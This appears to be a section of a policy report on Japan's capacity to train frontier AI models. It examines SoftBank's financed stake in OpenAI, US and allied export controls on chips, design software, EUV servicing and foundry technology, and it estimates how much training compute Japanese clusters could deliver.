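Japan's dependence on Nvidia matters most when it buys or replaces chips. Noetra is still waiting for the accelerators for Sakai, and the US government could restrict exports before they arrive. NEDO cites foreign trade controls as a reason for the state to fund FRONTia, but the same kind of controls could leave the project without a computer. After delivery, Noetra will need spare parts within months, and newer chips within a few years to keep improving its models.

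Noetra had little choice of supplier. If it had waited for a competitive Japanese training chip, it would have lost several years of experience in training large models, and Japan needs that experience at least as much as it needs its own chips.

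## SoftBank's money in OpenAI and American data centres

SoftBank Group has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI, more than ten times what the Japanese state has promised Noetra over five years. It owns about 13 percent of OpenAI, which trained GPT-6 Astra, but has no known right to use OpenAI's models or computers. SoftBank Group is also paying for American data centres meant largely for OpenAI. It could in principle sell some of these assets and buy accelerators for Japan, but that would take months at least, and the assets' prices would probably be lowest in the kind of crisis in which Japan would want the accelerators.

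### Two companies called SoftBank

SoftBank Group is an investment company that Masayoshi Son founded and still runs. It owns most of the chip designer Arm and about 40 percent of SoftBank Corp., and it manages the Vision Funds, which invest in technology companies.

SoftBank Corp., a Japanese telecoms company listed in Tokyo since 2018, is the SoftBank company that runs GPU clusters in Japan, owns the developer of the Sarashina models and helped found Noetra.

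SoftBank Corp. has its own lenders and outside shareholders, so if its parent, SoftBank Group, defaulted, the parent's creditors could not seize SoftBank Corp.'s clusters. But the parent could sell its SoftBank Corp. shares or press for larger dividends, which would leave less money for GPUs in Japan.

### Two years of payments

SoftBank Group started buying OpenAI shares in September 2024. It made its first very large payments under an agreement of March 2025 (SoftBank Group, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). In February 2026 it promised another $30 billion in three equal parts.

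| Date | Payment | Total so far | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | | |
| 26 December 2025 | $22.5 billion | $34.6 billion | About 11% |
| 1 April 2026 | $10 billion | $44.6 billion | |
| 1 July 2026 | $10 billion | $54.6 billion | |
| 1 October 2026 | $10 billion | $64.6 billion | About 13% |

The totals include $4.6 billion of other purchases between September 2024 and February 2026. SoftBank Group confirmed the final total and stake in its results of 10 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026).

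The price of the last $30 billion, set in February, valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. In early November, OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and SoftBank took part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). SoftBank's contribution is not public, so the $64.6 billion is probably out of date.

### What 13 percent of OpenAI gives SoftBank

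According to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), the company bought preferred shares, which turn into ordinary shares if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange. The published terms include no board seat and no right to models, weights or computing time. A private agreement could contain more, but there is no public sign of one.

SoftBank could not control OpenAI even with a much larger stake. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the business when the company reorganised in October 2025, according to Kaohoon International's *SoftBank Delivers Robust Q2 Earnings as Vision Fund and AI Bets Drive*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned only about 26 percent of the shares at that point, but it has a special right to appoint and remove all the directors. No SoftBank executive joined the board in the reorganisation.

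SoftBank has the ordinary protections of a large shareholder. OpenAI is now a Delaware public benefit corporation, and Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders a vote on changes that would harm that class in particular. Shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares can also sue if the directors fail to weigh the company's public purpose against profit. A large investor normally receives regular financial information and can ask to inspect certain company records, but none of these rights extend to the files that contain a model.

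Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the reorganisation, but its right to use OpenAI's models comes from a separate licence that runs until 2032. To get similar rights for Japan, SoftBank would have to negotiate its own licence, and OpenAI would have little reason to grant one to an investor that has already paid.

### The joint company in Japan

SoftBank and OpenAI have a joint venture in Japan called SB OAI Japan. OpenAI owns half of it, and SoftBank Group and SoftBank Corp. together own the other half. SoftBank Corp. (2025) announced the venture's launch in November 2025. Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank Group's chief financial officer, said its service would start in February 2026, according to Adnkronos (2026).

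The company sells "Crystal intelligence", a version of OpenAI's services for large businesses. Its engineers connect OpenAI's models to a customer's documents and software so that AI agents can, for example, draft reports or answer enquiries. SoftBank's own companies are meant to be major customers. When the partners announced the plan in February 2025, SoftBank said it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across the group, which is more than the state's first-year budget for Noetra's project.

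Engineers who do this work learn how to give an agent the right information, limit what it can touch and check its output, but they learn very little about training. A GENIAC company that adapts a downloaded Chinese model at least has the weights on its own machines and changes them itself, whereas OpenAI does not release the weights of its leading models. If OpenAI or the US government ended the service, the joint company would have customers and integration software but no model.

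SoftBank Corp. seems to see the difference, since it is still developing its own Sarashina models. But a Japanese business that is happy with Crystal intelligence has less reason to pay for a weaker domestic model.

### Stargate and SoftBank's own sites

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. They planned to spend $500 billion on American AI data centres over four years. SoftBank was to be responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman.

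OpenAI now uses the name Stargate for most of its large computing projects, including several that SoftBank neither owns nor finances. One of these is at Abilene, Texas, the most advanced of the early sites. The table shows Abilene and the main sites where SoftBank is directly involved.

| Site | Planned power | SoftBank's part | Stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | None; Crusoe built it for Oracle, which serves OpenAI | First buildings running in September 2025 |
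| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Its subsidiary SB Energy builds and operates it for OpenAI | Under development in January 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | No separate figure | Owns the site, a former car factory | Construction begun by September 2025 |
| PORTS-Pike, Pike County, Ohio | Up to 10 GW | SB Energy is the developer | Announced in 2026 |

The Milam County site alone would have eight times the planned power of SoftBank Corp.'s data centre at Sakai. But SoftBank's planned capacity is a poor guide to what it has built. In January 2026, SB Energy expected its first data centre buildings to open that year. The 10-gigawatt campus in Pike County would need about ten times the power of the largest AI data centre running today.

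The spending on power equipment is firmer evidence that the project is more than an announcement. By the end of September 2026, a SoftBank subsidiary called Silver Bands 7 had paid $9.48 billion for generating equipment and for places in manufacturers' queues, according to 日本時事新聞. It then had to revise its plans because the requirements of its existing and future sites had changed, which suggests that the designs were far from settled.

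SoftBank is also bringing in money from outside investors. Nvidia has promised to invest $3 billion in SB Energy, which plans to list on the stock market, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026). On 30 September SoftBank Group completed its $3.1 billion purchase of DigitalBridge, an American firm that invests in data centres and telecoms towers. DigitalBridge mostly manages money for outside investors, so SoftBank does not fully own all the data centres in DigitalBridge's funds.

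SoftBank's role does not give it a frontier computer of its own in any of these places. At Milam County it is more like a landlord and power supplier. OpenAI has contracted for the capacity, so SB Energy could not use it for a Japanese developer's training run without breaking that contract.

### How SoftBank borrowed the money

SoftBank lacked the spare cash for the $30 billion it promised OpenAI in February 2026, so it used a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company takes while it arranges longer-term finance. Five banks, three of them Japanese (Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG), offered up to $40 billion for a year without collateral, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank drew $30 billion and repaid the last $25.9 billion on 15 September, six months early.

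It replaced the bridge loan with several other kinds of debt:

- **A term loan.** About 20 banks lent $11.87 billion for two years, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026).
- **A margin loan on Arm shares.** SoftBank borrowed another $5 billion, which took the loan to about $25 billion. If Arm's share price falls far enough, lenders can usually demand more collateral, and sell the shares if they don't get it.
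- **A prepaid forward on Intel shares.** SoftBank received $7.35 billion at once and must later hand over Intel shares or their value. It used its whole Intel holding for this.

SoftBank funded its October payment to OpenAI with bonds. It had issued $11.1 billion of them in dollars and euros in September, according to KSL's *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push*. Credit agencies rate SoftBank below investment grade, so it pays more to borrow than safer companies do. The issue was the largest ever by a company with such a rating, according to Reuters, as cited in IT之家's *软银完成对OpenAI最后一笔投资，300亿美元承诺全部到位* (2026).

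SoftBank has also borrowed against its OpenAI shares, raising $10 billion in August for general purposes, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank would have to deal with those lenders before selling any of the stake.

SoftBank's finance costs were ¥791 billion in the six months to September 2026, more than the ¥772 billion for the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026). Part of the increase was a one-off charge for repaying the bridge loan early, but most of the debt that replaced the loan will continue to bear interest.

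### How much strain SoftBank can take

SoftBank Group lost ¥1.1 trillion ($7 billion) between July and September 2026, after making a profit of ¥2.5 trillion in the same months of 2025. The 2025 profit came largely from raising the estimated value of its OpenAI stake. In September 2026 SoftBank left that estimate unchanged, so it had no similar gain to offset its costs.

The largest cost was a loss of $3.73 billion on the power equipment. About $2.85 billion was advance payments that suppliers would not return, and the rest came from changing or settling contracts. So SoftBank lost roughly 30 percent of what it had paid for equipment. Goto said competition for generators had forced SoftBank to order before it knew the final specifications. The suppliers will give SoftBank discounts of up to $2.1 billion if it buys from them over the next ten years.

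Accounts differ on which site caused the loss. 凤凰网, relaying Reuters, includes the Pike County project among those affected, while 日本時事新聞 quotes SoftBank's statement, in its presentation, that the loss had nothing to do with PORTS-Pike. SoftBank's own statement is the better evidence. The confusion may be due to Silver Bands 7 buying equipment for both Pike County and other sites.

SoftBank judges its financial safety by its loan-to-value ratio, which is its net debt divided by the value of its investments. The ratio was 15.9 percent at the end of September. SoftBank aims to keep it below 25 percent in normal times and 35 percent in an emergency.

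SoftBank's net asset value (its investments minus its net debt) was ¥59.8 trillion, which implies investments of about ¥71 trillion and net debt of ¥11.3 trillion. The October payment to OpenAI added about ¥1.6 trillion to both, which raised the ratio of net debt to investments to about 18 percent. The investments would then have to lose about 29 percent of their value for the ratio to reach 25 percent, and about half for it to reach 35 percent.

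These figures somewhat understate SoftBank's debt relative to its investments. In its annual report, SoftBank Group says it leaves loans backed by particular assets out of the calculation and subtracts the same amount from the value of the investments. Adding the $25 billion borrowed against Arm and the $10 billion borrowed against OpenAI back to both the debt and the value of the investments gives a ratio of about 24 percent.

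A 29 percent fall is also quite possible. Net asset value dropped by 17 percent between June and September, and AI shares kept falling in November. On 20 November SoftBank's own shares fell by as much as 16.6 percent in a day, according to EconoTimes, after already losing almost half their value since early June. This fall shows how worried investors are and makes issuing new shares an expensive way to raise money, but it does not trigger repayment of any loan described above, because SoftBank did not pledge its own shares.

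SoftBank had ¥5 trillion of cash and similar reserves at the end of September, before its last payment to OpenAI, so it is not close to running out of money. The danger is that its main assets all depend on AI. If AI valuations fell, its collateral would lose value at the same time as its OpenAI stake became hardest to sell.

### What SoftBank could sell

Listed shares are the easiest to turn into cash. SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). Its stake in Arm is worth far more but would take longer to sell. SoftBank owns such a large majority of Arm that only a small part of the shares normally trades, so a rushed sale would push the price down. Lenders also have a claim on some of SoftBank's Arm shares.

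Selling the OpenAI stake would be harder. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing, so SoftBank would need private buyers and probably OpenAI's consent. OpenAI's own fundraising gives an indication of private demand. After more than a month of talks, it had raised a first $11 billion of the $30 billion it originally wanted, at a lower valuation than it had asked for, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*. SoftBank's stake is worth more than ten times the amount raised.

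A sale could still raise a lot of money. The table shows what the 13 percent stake would be worth at several valuations of OpenAI. It leaves out tax, the $10 billion loan and the small dilution from the new round.

| Valuation of OpenAI | SoftBank's 13 percent | Compared with $64.6 billion paid |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $163 billion | $98 billion gain |
| $852 billion (March 2026) | $111 billion | $46 billion gain |
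| $500 billion | $65 billion | About even |
| $250 billion | $33 billion | $32 billion loss |

The accelerators for a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $15 billion at the $40,000 per H100-equivalent assumed earlier for Amazon. SoftBank could pay for them by selling a tenth of its stake at November's price, or about half if OpenAI had lost four-fifths of its value. A sale of a few billion dollars might take weeks or months. Selling most of the stake would probably take more than a year, since even after a listing, large shareholders usually have to wait about six months before they can sell.

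The data centres are an even worse source of cash. A buyer of a half-built site would want a discount for the risk, and the equipment deposits show how much SoftBank can lose just by changing its plans. The buildings, substations and grid connections also can't be moved out of America.

SoftBank's capital could also lose much of its value just when Japan might want it. If governments agreed to stop frontier training, OpenAI's value would fall sharply, since investors are paying for models it has yet to build. A war over Taiwan would do similar damage by cutting off the chips that OpenAI and Arm's customers rely on. The safest time to move the money to Japan is before there are signs of trouble, but that is when SoftBank has the least reason to do it.

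### What the Japanese state could compel

The Japanese state has no golden share in SoftBank Group and no contract that lets it direct the group's investments. The group also holds its OpenAI stake through Vision Fund 2, a partnership registered in Jersey and managed from London.

Japan's foreign exchange law allows ministers to require licences for overseas payments and investments in some emergencies. They could use it to stop SoftBank from sending more money abroad, but not to make it sell what it already owns. Parliament would probably have to pass a new law to force a sale, and the constitution requires fair compensation when the state takes private property.

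Such a law has a precedent. Britain took over its citizens' American shares early in the Second World War to pay for weapons. In 1941 it made the textile company Courtaulds sell its American subsidiary within days. The sale raised about $54 million, roughly half of what a tribunal later decided the business had been worth. A determined government can therefore bring home money invested abroad, but buyers pay less when they know a sale is rushed and forced. Britain also had the cooperation of the American government, which wanted the sale.

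Except in wartime, the Japanese government would rely on persuasion. It has plenty of ways to make a request hard to refuse, because it regulates the three Japanese banks that lent to SoftBank for OpenAI, allocates the radio frequencies that SoftBank Corp. needs and has subsidised the company's GPUs. Building a large cluster in Japan might even suit Son, who would own it. A request to sell OpenAI shares at a loss would meet much more resistance, and SoftBank's other shareholders could object.

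No power over SoftBank would get Japan a copy of GPT-6 Astra. SoftBank does not have one to hand over.

### Whether the money would otherwise have gone to Japan

The comparison with domestic projects looks bad for SoftBank. Its $64.6 billion is about ¥10 trillion, four times the state's research funding for Rapidus so far. Rapidus, which SoftBank Corp. helped to found, is still trying to raise about ¥1.2 trillion for production equipment.

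But probably little of this money was ever available for Japanese projects. SoftBank raised a lot of it by borrowing from foreign lenders and by selling or pledging foreign shares. Investors bought its bonds because they thought its assets would cover the debt, and few would have lent on the same terms for a foundry without large orders. Japan also has plenty of savings, but Rapidus and the model developers are short of people willing to take a risk on them.

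Some of the money comes from Japan. SoftBank issued ¥1 trillion of yen bonds between July and September 2026, as much as the state has promised Noetra over five years. Japanese banks have also lent SoftBank large sums, so a collapse in AI shares could make them more cautious about lending to Rapidus just as it needed loans.

The Japanese state is also helping to send money to America. In a 2025 trade agreement, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, mostly through state-backed loans and guarantees. In February 2026 the two governments chose a $33 billion gas power station near Portsmouth, Ohio, as one of the first projects, with SB Energy as its operator. That is more than five times the maximum funding for Noetra, although loans should be repaid, unlike money spent on a research contract. Japan accepted the agreement to protect its car exports,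 and AI was a minor consideration.

The best argument that SoftBank's spending gives Japan a position in frontier AI is that SoftBank will learn to build data centres at a scale nobody has tried in Japan. Engineers who have connected a gigawatt of power to a data centre could do it again in Hokkaido. But most of SB Energy's staff are in America, so SoftBank would have to move some of them to Japan or send Japanese engineers to work beside them. Moving a few dozen people would cost almost nothing by SoftBank's standards, and might add more to Japan's latent capacity than another billion dollars of OpenAI shares.

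SoftBank could also have used its money to bargain for something in Japan, such as a large OpenAI training cluster at Sakai with Japanese engineers on the team. Its leverage was greatest while it still owed OpenAI tens of billions of dollars. It made the last promised payment on 1 October 2026, and its published terms include no such condition.

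## Foreign suppliers and governments that could say no

As of December 2026, Japanese buyers need no American licence for Nvidia's accelerators. The US government could change that within days, and the home governments of Japan's other main suppliers could also stop or slow a frontier effort. SoftBank's capital offers little protection, because five of the things Japan needs most each come from a single foreign company or a few companies in one country.

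| Supplier | Legal instrument | Japan's treatment now | When a refusal would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | American export rules | No licence needed | At once for new chips, over years for installed ones |
| Makers of chip-design software | American export rules | No licence needed | As software keys expire |
| ASML | Dutch and EU export controls, some American rules | Exports allowed | Within weeks or months |
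| IBM | Contract, patents, American technology controls | Transfer allowed | Mostly at the next generation |
| TSMC | Taiwanese investment and security laws | 3 nanometres approved | At once for new designs, within months for production |

### How far American export rules reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. Its latest rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers these countries likely routes for smuggling. Older requirements cover China, Russia, the Gulf states and many other countries, but Japan is on neither list.

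The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which BIS announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with generous exemptions for Japan and 17 other close partners. It also included a control on the weights of advanced American models, so its end removes one legal obstacle for any American developer that wants to share a model with a Japanese company.

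Under the "foreign direct product rule", American export rules also cover chips made abroad if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule covers the accelerators that TSMC makes in Taiwan and would cover any that Rapidus makes in Hokkaido. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it dropped the rest of the Biden framework.

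High-bandwidth memory is on the same control list. In 2024, BIS set the threshold low enough to cover every type then in production, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Buying memory from South Korea would therefore not get around an American refusal.

The foreign direct product rule only establishes that American law applies. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the use, and sales to Japanese buyers normally do not require one today. If that changed, Rapidus could need American permission to sell to a customer in Tokyo. American officials could not stop the delivery, but they could cut Rapidus off from American machines and software afterwards.

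The November rule also covers how data centres use chips they already have. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence if it provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A Japanese cloud company that rented a cluster of that size to a Chinese developer would need American permission, even if it had bought the chips years earlier.

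BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS has now narrowed that position considerably. The new control does not restrict Japanese developers, but BIS could readily use it as a model for a rule that did, such as one requiring a licence for any data centre that supplied more than a set amount of computing to a named Japanese project.

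Such a change could come quickly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the November list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, without a vote in Congress. BIS filed the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, before taking public comments. BIS can move even faster by writing to a single company, as it did in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that exports of its H20 chip to China needed a licence.

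Rules aimed at China can also inconvenience allies. The November rule makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to show that a chip from an unfamiliar designer is not a restricted AI chip. South Korean companies fear that this will slow their business with designers in third countries, according to ETNews's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026). Rapidus could have the same problem because it hopes to attract small customers from around the world.

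### Nvidia's chips and software

Noetra is the most exposed of Nvidia's Japanese customers. If the United States refused an export licence before Noetra's Rubin accelerators arrived, the project would have to rely on machines already in Japan.

A refusal after delivery would do much less damage at first. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and copies of its software that customers have already installed would keep working, but the cluster would shrink as parts failed. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B and traced about 220 of them to the GPUs or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of its 16,384 H100s in a year. At that rate, Noetra would still have about three-quarters of its accelerators after three years. Real losses should be lower because a restart or repair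 fixes many faults, although Rubin's denser racks may be less reliable.

Software would become a problem more gradually. Engineers could keep training models with the versions they had, but they would have to fix bugs and security holes without Nvidia's help.

### Design software

Modern processors are too complex to design by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to place billions of transistors, route the wires between them and check that the result will work. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the market along with Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States. Rapidus is working with all three on tools for its 2-nanometre process. Zuken, a Japanese company, mainly makes software for circuit boards.

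Customers usually buy EDA licences for a fixed period, often about three years, and need a software key to run the programs. BIS clarified its controls on such keys in December 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024). An American ban could therefore require suppliers to withhold new keys as well as new software.

The United States has already used this power against China. In late May 2025 BIS told the three companies that they needed licences to sell there, and they began suspending sales and support within days. The government lifted the restriction about five weeks later, during trade talks. Under a similar ban on Japan, a factory could keep making chips for which it already had masks, but work on any accelerator still in design would stall, and Rapidus's design kits would be of little use to customers without supported tools.

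### ASML's machines and the people who service them

The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's EUV scanners under EU and national rules. An EU-wide authorisation covers most sensitive exports to Japan, and Rapidus received its first scanner without any reported difficulty. The Chinese foundry SMIC ordered an EUV scanner in 2018, but the United States lobbied the Dutch government to block it, and ASML never received a licence to ship it. The United States also has some direct influence, because ASML makes key parts of the light source in San Diego.

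An EUV scanner needs far more upkeep than an accelerator. A laser produces the scanner's light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Tin slowly builds up on the mirror that collects the light, and technicians must clean or replace the mirror and service the droplet generator. ASML planned to station 40 to 50 engineers near Rapidus's factory for this kind of work. Without them and their spare parts, the scanner's output would probably start falling within weeks and could stop within months. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable TSMC's EUV scanners remotely, but nobody has said publicly whether it could do the same to Rapidus's scanner in Hokkaido.

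American equipment makers could withdraw their staff within days. They pulled engineers out of the memory-chip maker YMTC that quickly in October 2022, after BIS barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories.

Japan could fall back on older lithography. Nikon makes scanners that use 193-nanometre light, and SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips with similar machines from ASML by exposing each layer several times. The chips would be slower and the yields lower. Rapidus would also have to spend years developing a different process first.

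### IBM's licence

IBM could stop helping Rapidus by terminating its contract, or the American government could order it to stop. Since September 2024, the United States has restricted exports of gate-all-around transistor technology to nearly every country, with exemptions for partners that adopt matching controls. Japan introduced its own control on the technology the same month.

Rapidus would keep most of what it has learned, because its engineers have already brought the process back to Chitose. But they would lose the people best able to help with the SRAM problem, and that might delay them by months or years. The loss would be greater for the planned 1.4-nanometre generation.

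IBM's patents would be a smaller obstacle within Japan. Japanese patent law lets the industry minister grant a licence without the owner's consent when the public interest particularly requires it. But that licence would be valid only in Japan, so IBM could still sue over chips sold in the United States.

### TSMC and Taiwan's limits

TSMC needs approval from Taiwan's government for large investments abroad, and a 2025 amendment to Taiwan's industrial innovation law lets the government reject them on security grounds. Officials have said that TSMC's foreign plants should stay two generations behind its most advanced process at home. If TSMC starts 1.4-nanometre production in 2028 as planned, 3 nanometres will be exactly two generations behind when the second Kumamoto plant opens. Under that limit, TSMC could bring 2-nanometre production to Japan only after it starts production on a process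 newer than 1.4 nanometres in Taiwan.

Taiwan also protects its chip technology with criminal law. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, allegedly to help Tokyo Electron win more equipment orders. They later charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. The case should make Japanese companies cautious about learning TSMC's methods by hiring its staff.

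Japan could penalise TSMC under the terms of the Kumamoto subsidy for abandoning the plant, but it could not make Taiwan keep sending engineers. If Taiwan recalled them, work on new designs would stop almost immediately, while production of existing chips might continue for some months. Taiwan has less reason than the United States to object to a Japanese AI project, but it depends on American protection and would find it hard to refuse an American request.

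### What Japan and the United States have agreed

None of the recent agreements published by Japan and the United States guarantees Japan a supply of chips. The main one is the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025), signed in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. In it, the two governments say they intend to promote exports of Japanese and American AI hardware, models and software, and to cooperate on advanced semiconductors and high-performance computing. They also promise "rigorous enforcement" of existing technology protections. The memorandum is not legally binding and does not commit either government to spend money. Either can withdraw, by default with 180 days' notice.

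In a joint statement in October 2026, Japan and the United States said they would work together on physical AI through research programmes and a study of supply chains, according to IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026). Japan is to contribute its hardware, robot manufacturing and industrial data, and the United States its AI models. This arrangement suits Japan's factories but leaves frontier models to the Americans. The governments also extended their 1988 science agreement indefinitely.

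The largest research commitment is a $1 billion partnership from June 2026, which made Japan the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, an American programme for using AI in science. Eleven teams from 12 American national laboratories and 12 Japanese institutions have started work on subjects such as fusion and new materials. Japanese scientists will gain experience with AI from these projects but are unlikely to learn how to train a frontier model.

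Much more money is going to the United States. Japan's trade minister said AI and chips would feature prominently in the third round of its $550 billion investment programme (Stan, 2026, *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*). In October the two governments chose an American semiconductor plant for that round, according to *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

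On 15 November 2026 the US State Department released the San Francisco Declaration, in which Japan, the United States and eight other countries promised to protect sensitive AI technology. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes it as aimed at China. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

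Singapore also signed the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The same day, BIS announced a new rule requiring a licence for chip imports by five countries, including Singapore. Singapore is not a treaty ally like Japan, and BIS's concern was smuggling. Still, joining an American technology agreement evidently does not protect a country from American export controls.

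### What Japan could withhold

Japan's strongest answer to a refusal would be an embargo on its chipmaking materials and machines. It could also stop funding the $550 billion programme or start selling its US government bonds, of which it owns more than any other foreign country. Each would harm Japan too. An embargo would hurt its exporters and could halt TSMC's plants in Kumamoto. Under the investment agreement, the United States can raise tariffs on Japanese goods if Japan does not pay for a chosen project. A bond sale would reduce the value of the bonds Japan still held. Japan also relies on American forces for its defence. These threats might persuade Washington to settle a trade dispute, but they would be much less credible if American leaders thought a Japanese AI project endangered US security.

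### Would the United States refuse an ally?

The reassuring view is that Japan's dependence hardly matters because its alliance with the United States makes a refusal so unlikely. Prime Minister Takaichi said in September 2026 that the two countries were "now allies with the highest mutual trust" (The Straits Times, *PM Takaichi says Japan, US agree to collaborate on various issues*, 2026). Such remarks are routine after most political meetings, so American behaviour is better evidence. BIS has tightened its chip controls repeatedly since 2022 and spared Japan every time. When it extended its controls on foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The United States also has commercial reasons to keep selling, since it wants other countries to build on American chips and cutting off Japan would give every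 other ally a reason to look for alternatives.

The opposing view is that this good record is weak evidence of what would happen if Japan needed to act alone, because it comes from years in which Japan wanted nothing the United States seriously opposed. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop frontier training and Japan later decided to start, American leaders would have a strong reason to refuse chips, software and servicing, because a Japanese training run could wreck the agreement.

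The history of military technology supports this second view. When Japan developed a fighter based on the American F-16 in the late 1980s, the United States withheld the source code for the flight controls, and Japanese engineers had to write their own. Congress later banned exports of the F-22, which Japan wanted to buy. The alliance survived both disputes, so the United States can evidently trust Japan in general and still refuse it a particular technology.

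The first view is more accurate in ordinary years. Noetra will very probably receive its accelerators, and ASML will keep servicing Rapidus's scanner. Delays are more likely than an outright ban, since an American administration could hold up a delivery to gain something in a trade negotiation, as it used tariffs in 2025. Noetra's tight schedule makes it vulnerable to that kind of pressure.

The second view is much stronger for a restart against American wishes. But if China broke an agreement, the United States might want Japan's help, and could supply chips and engineers faster than Japan could develop its own. Japan's latent capacity is therefore much greater when it acts with Washington than when it acts alone.

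The United States might not need export controls to stop Japan from acting alone, because a Japanese government that relied on American protection against China would have to consider the alliance before the supply of spare parts. If it went ahead anyway, it would have to rely mainly on the accelerators already in the country. The obvious precaution would be to buy many more beforehand than its known projects needed, but Nvidia and the American government would see the orders.

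## How large a model Japan could train, and how soon

Japan could use its largest public machine to train a model with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP within a year. That is roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, and roughly a fiftieth of a frontier run in late 2026. Noetra's cluster should allow a run of between 3 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the first half of 2029, depending mainly on numerical precision. The frontier will probably have moved well past that by then. A larger run would have to wait until about 2030 even with American help, and into the 2030s without it.

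### From chips to training FLOP

ABCI's *Computing Resource* gives each of ABCI 3.0's 766 servers a peak of 8.122 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. According to The Next Platform (2024), the total leaves out the doubling for matrices that are half zeros, so it is a fair starting point for a training estimate. If one project had the whole machine for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation:

766 × 8.122 × 10¹⁵ = 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at peak

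6.2 × 10¹⁸ × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds = 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At that rate ABCI 3.0 would need 98 days to repeat the training of GPT-4.

Noetra plans to install 27,500 Rubin accelerators. NVIDIA lists a peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit. On the same assumptions, the cluster could perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits or 1.5 × 10²⁷ at 8 bits.

Eight-bit numbers are less exact than 16-bit ones, but a chip can multiply them faster and they take up half the memory. DeepSeek used them for most of the multiplication for its V3 model, so they work for at least some large models. An H200 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while a Rubin runs more than four times as fast. Noetra's cluster will therefore be about 40 times as fast as ABCI 3.0 at 8 bits but only 18 times as fast at 16 bits. The announced "at least 30 times" is accurate for 8-bit arithmetic,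 but multiplying ABCI's 16-bit result by 30 would overstate Noetra's 16-bit performance.

| Machine | 90 days at 16 bits | 90 days at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Noetra's cluster | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips (GPT-6 Astra) | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

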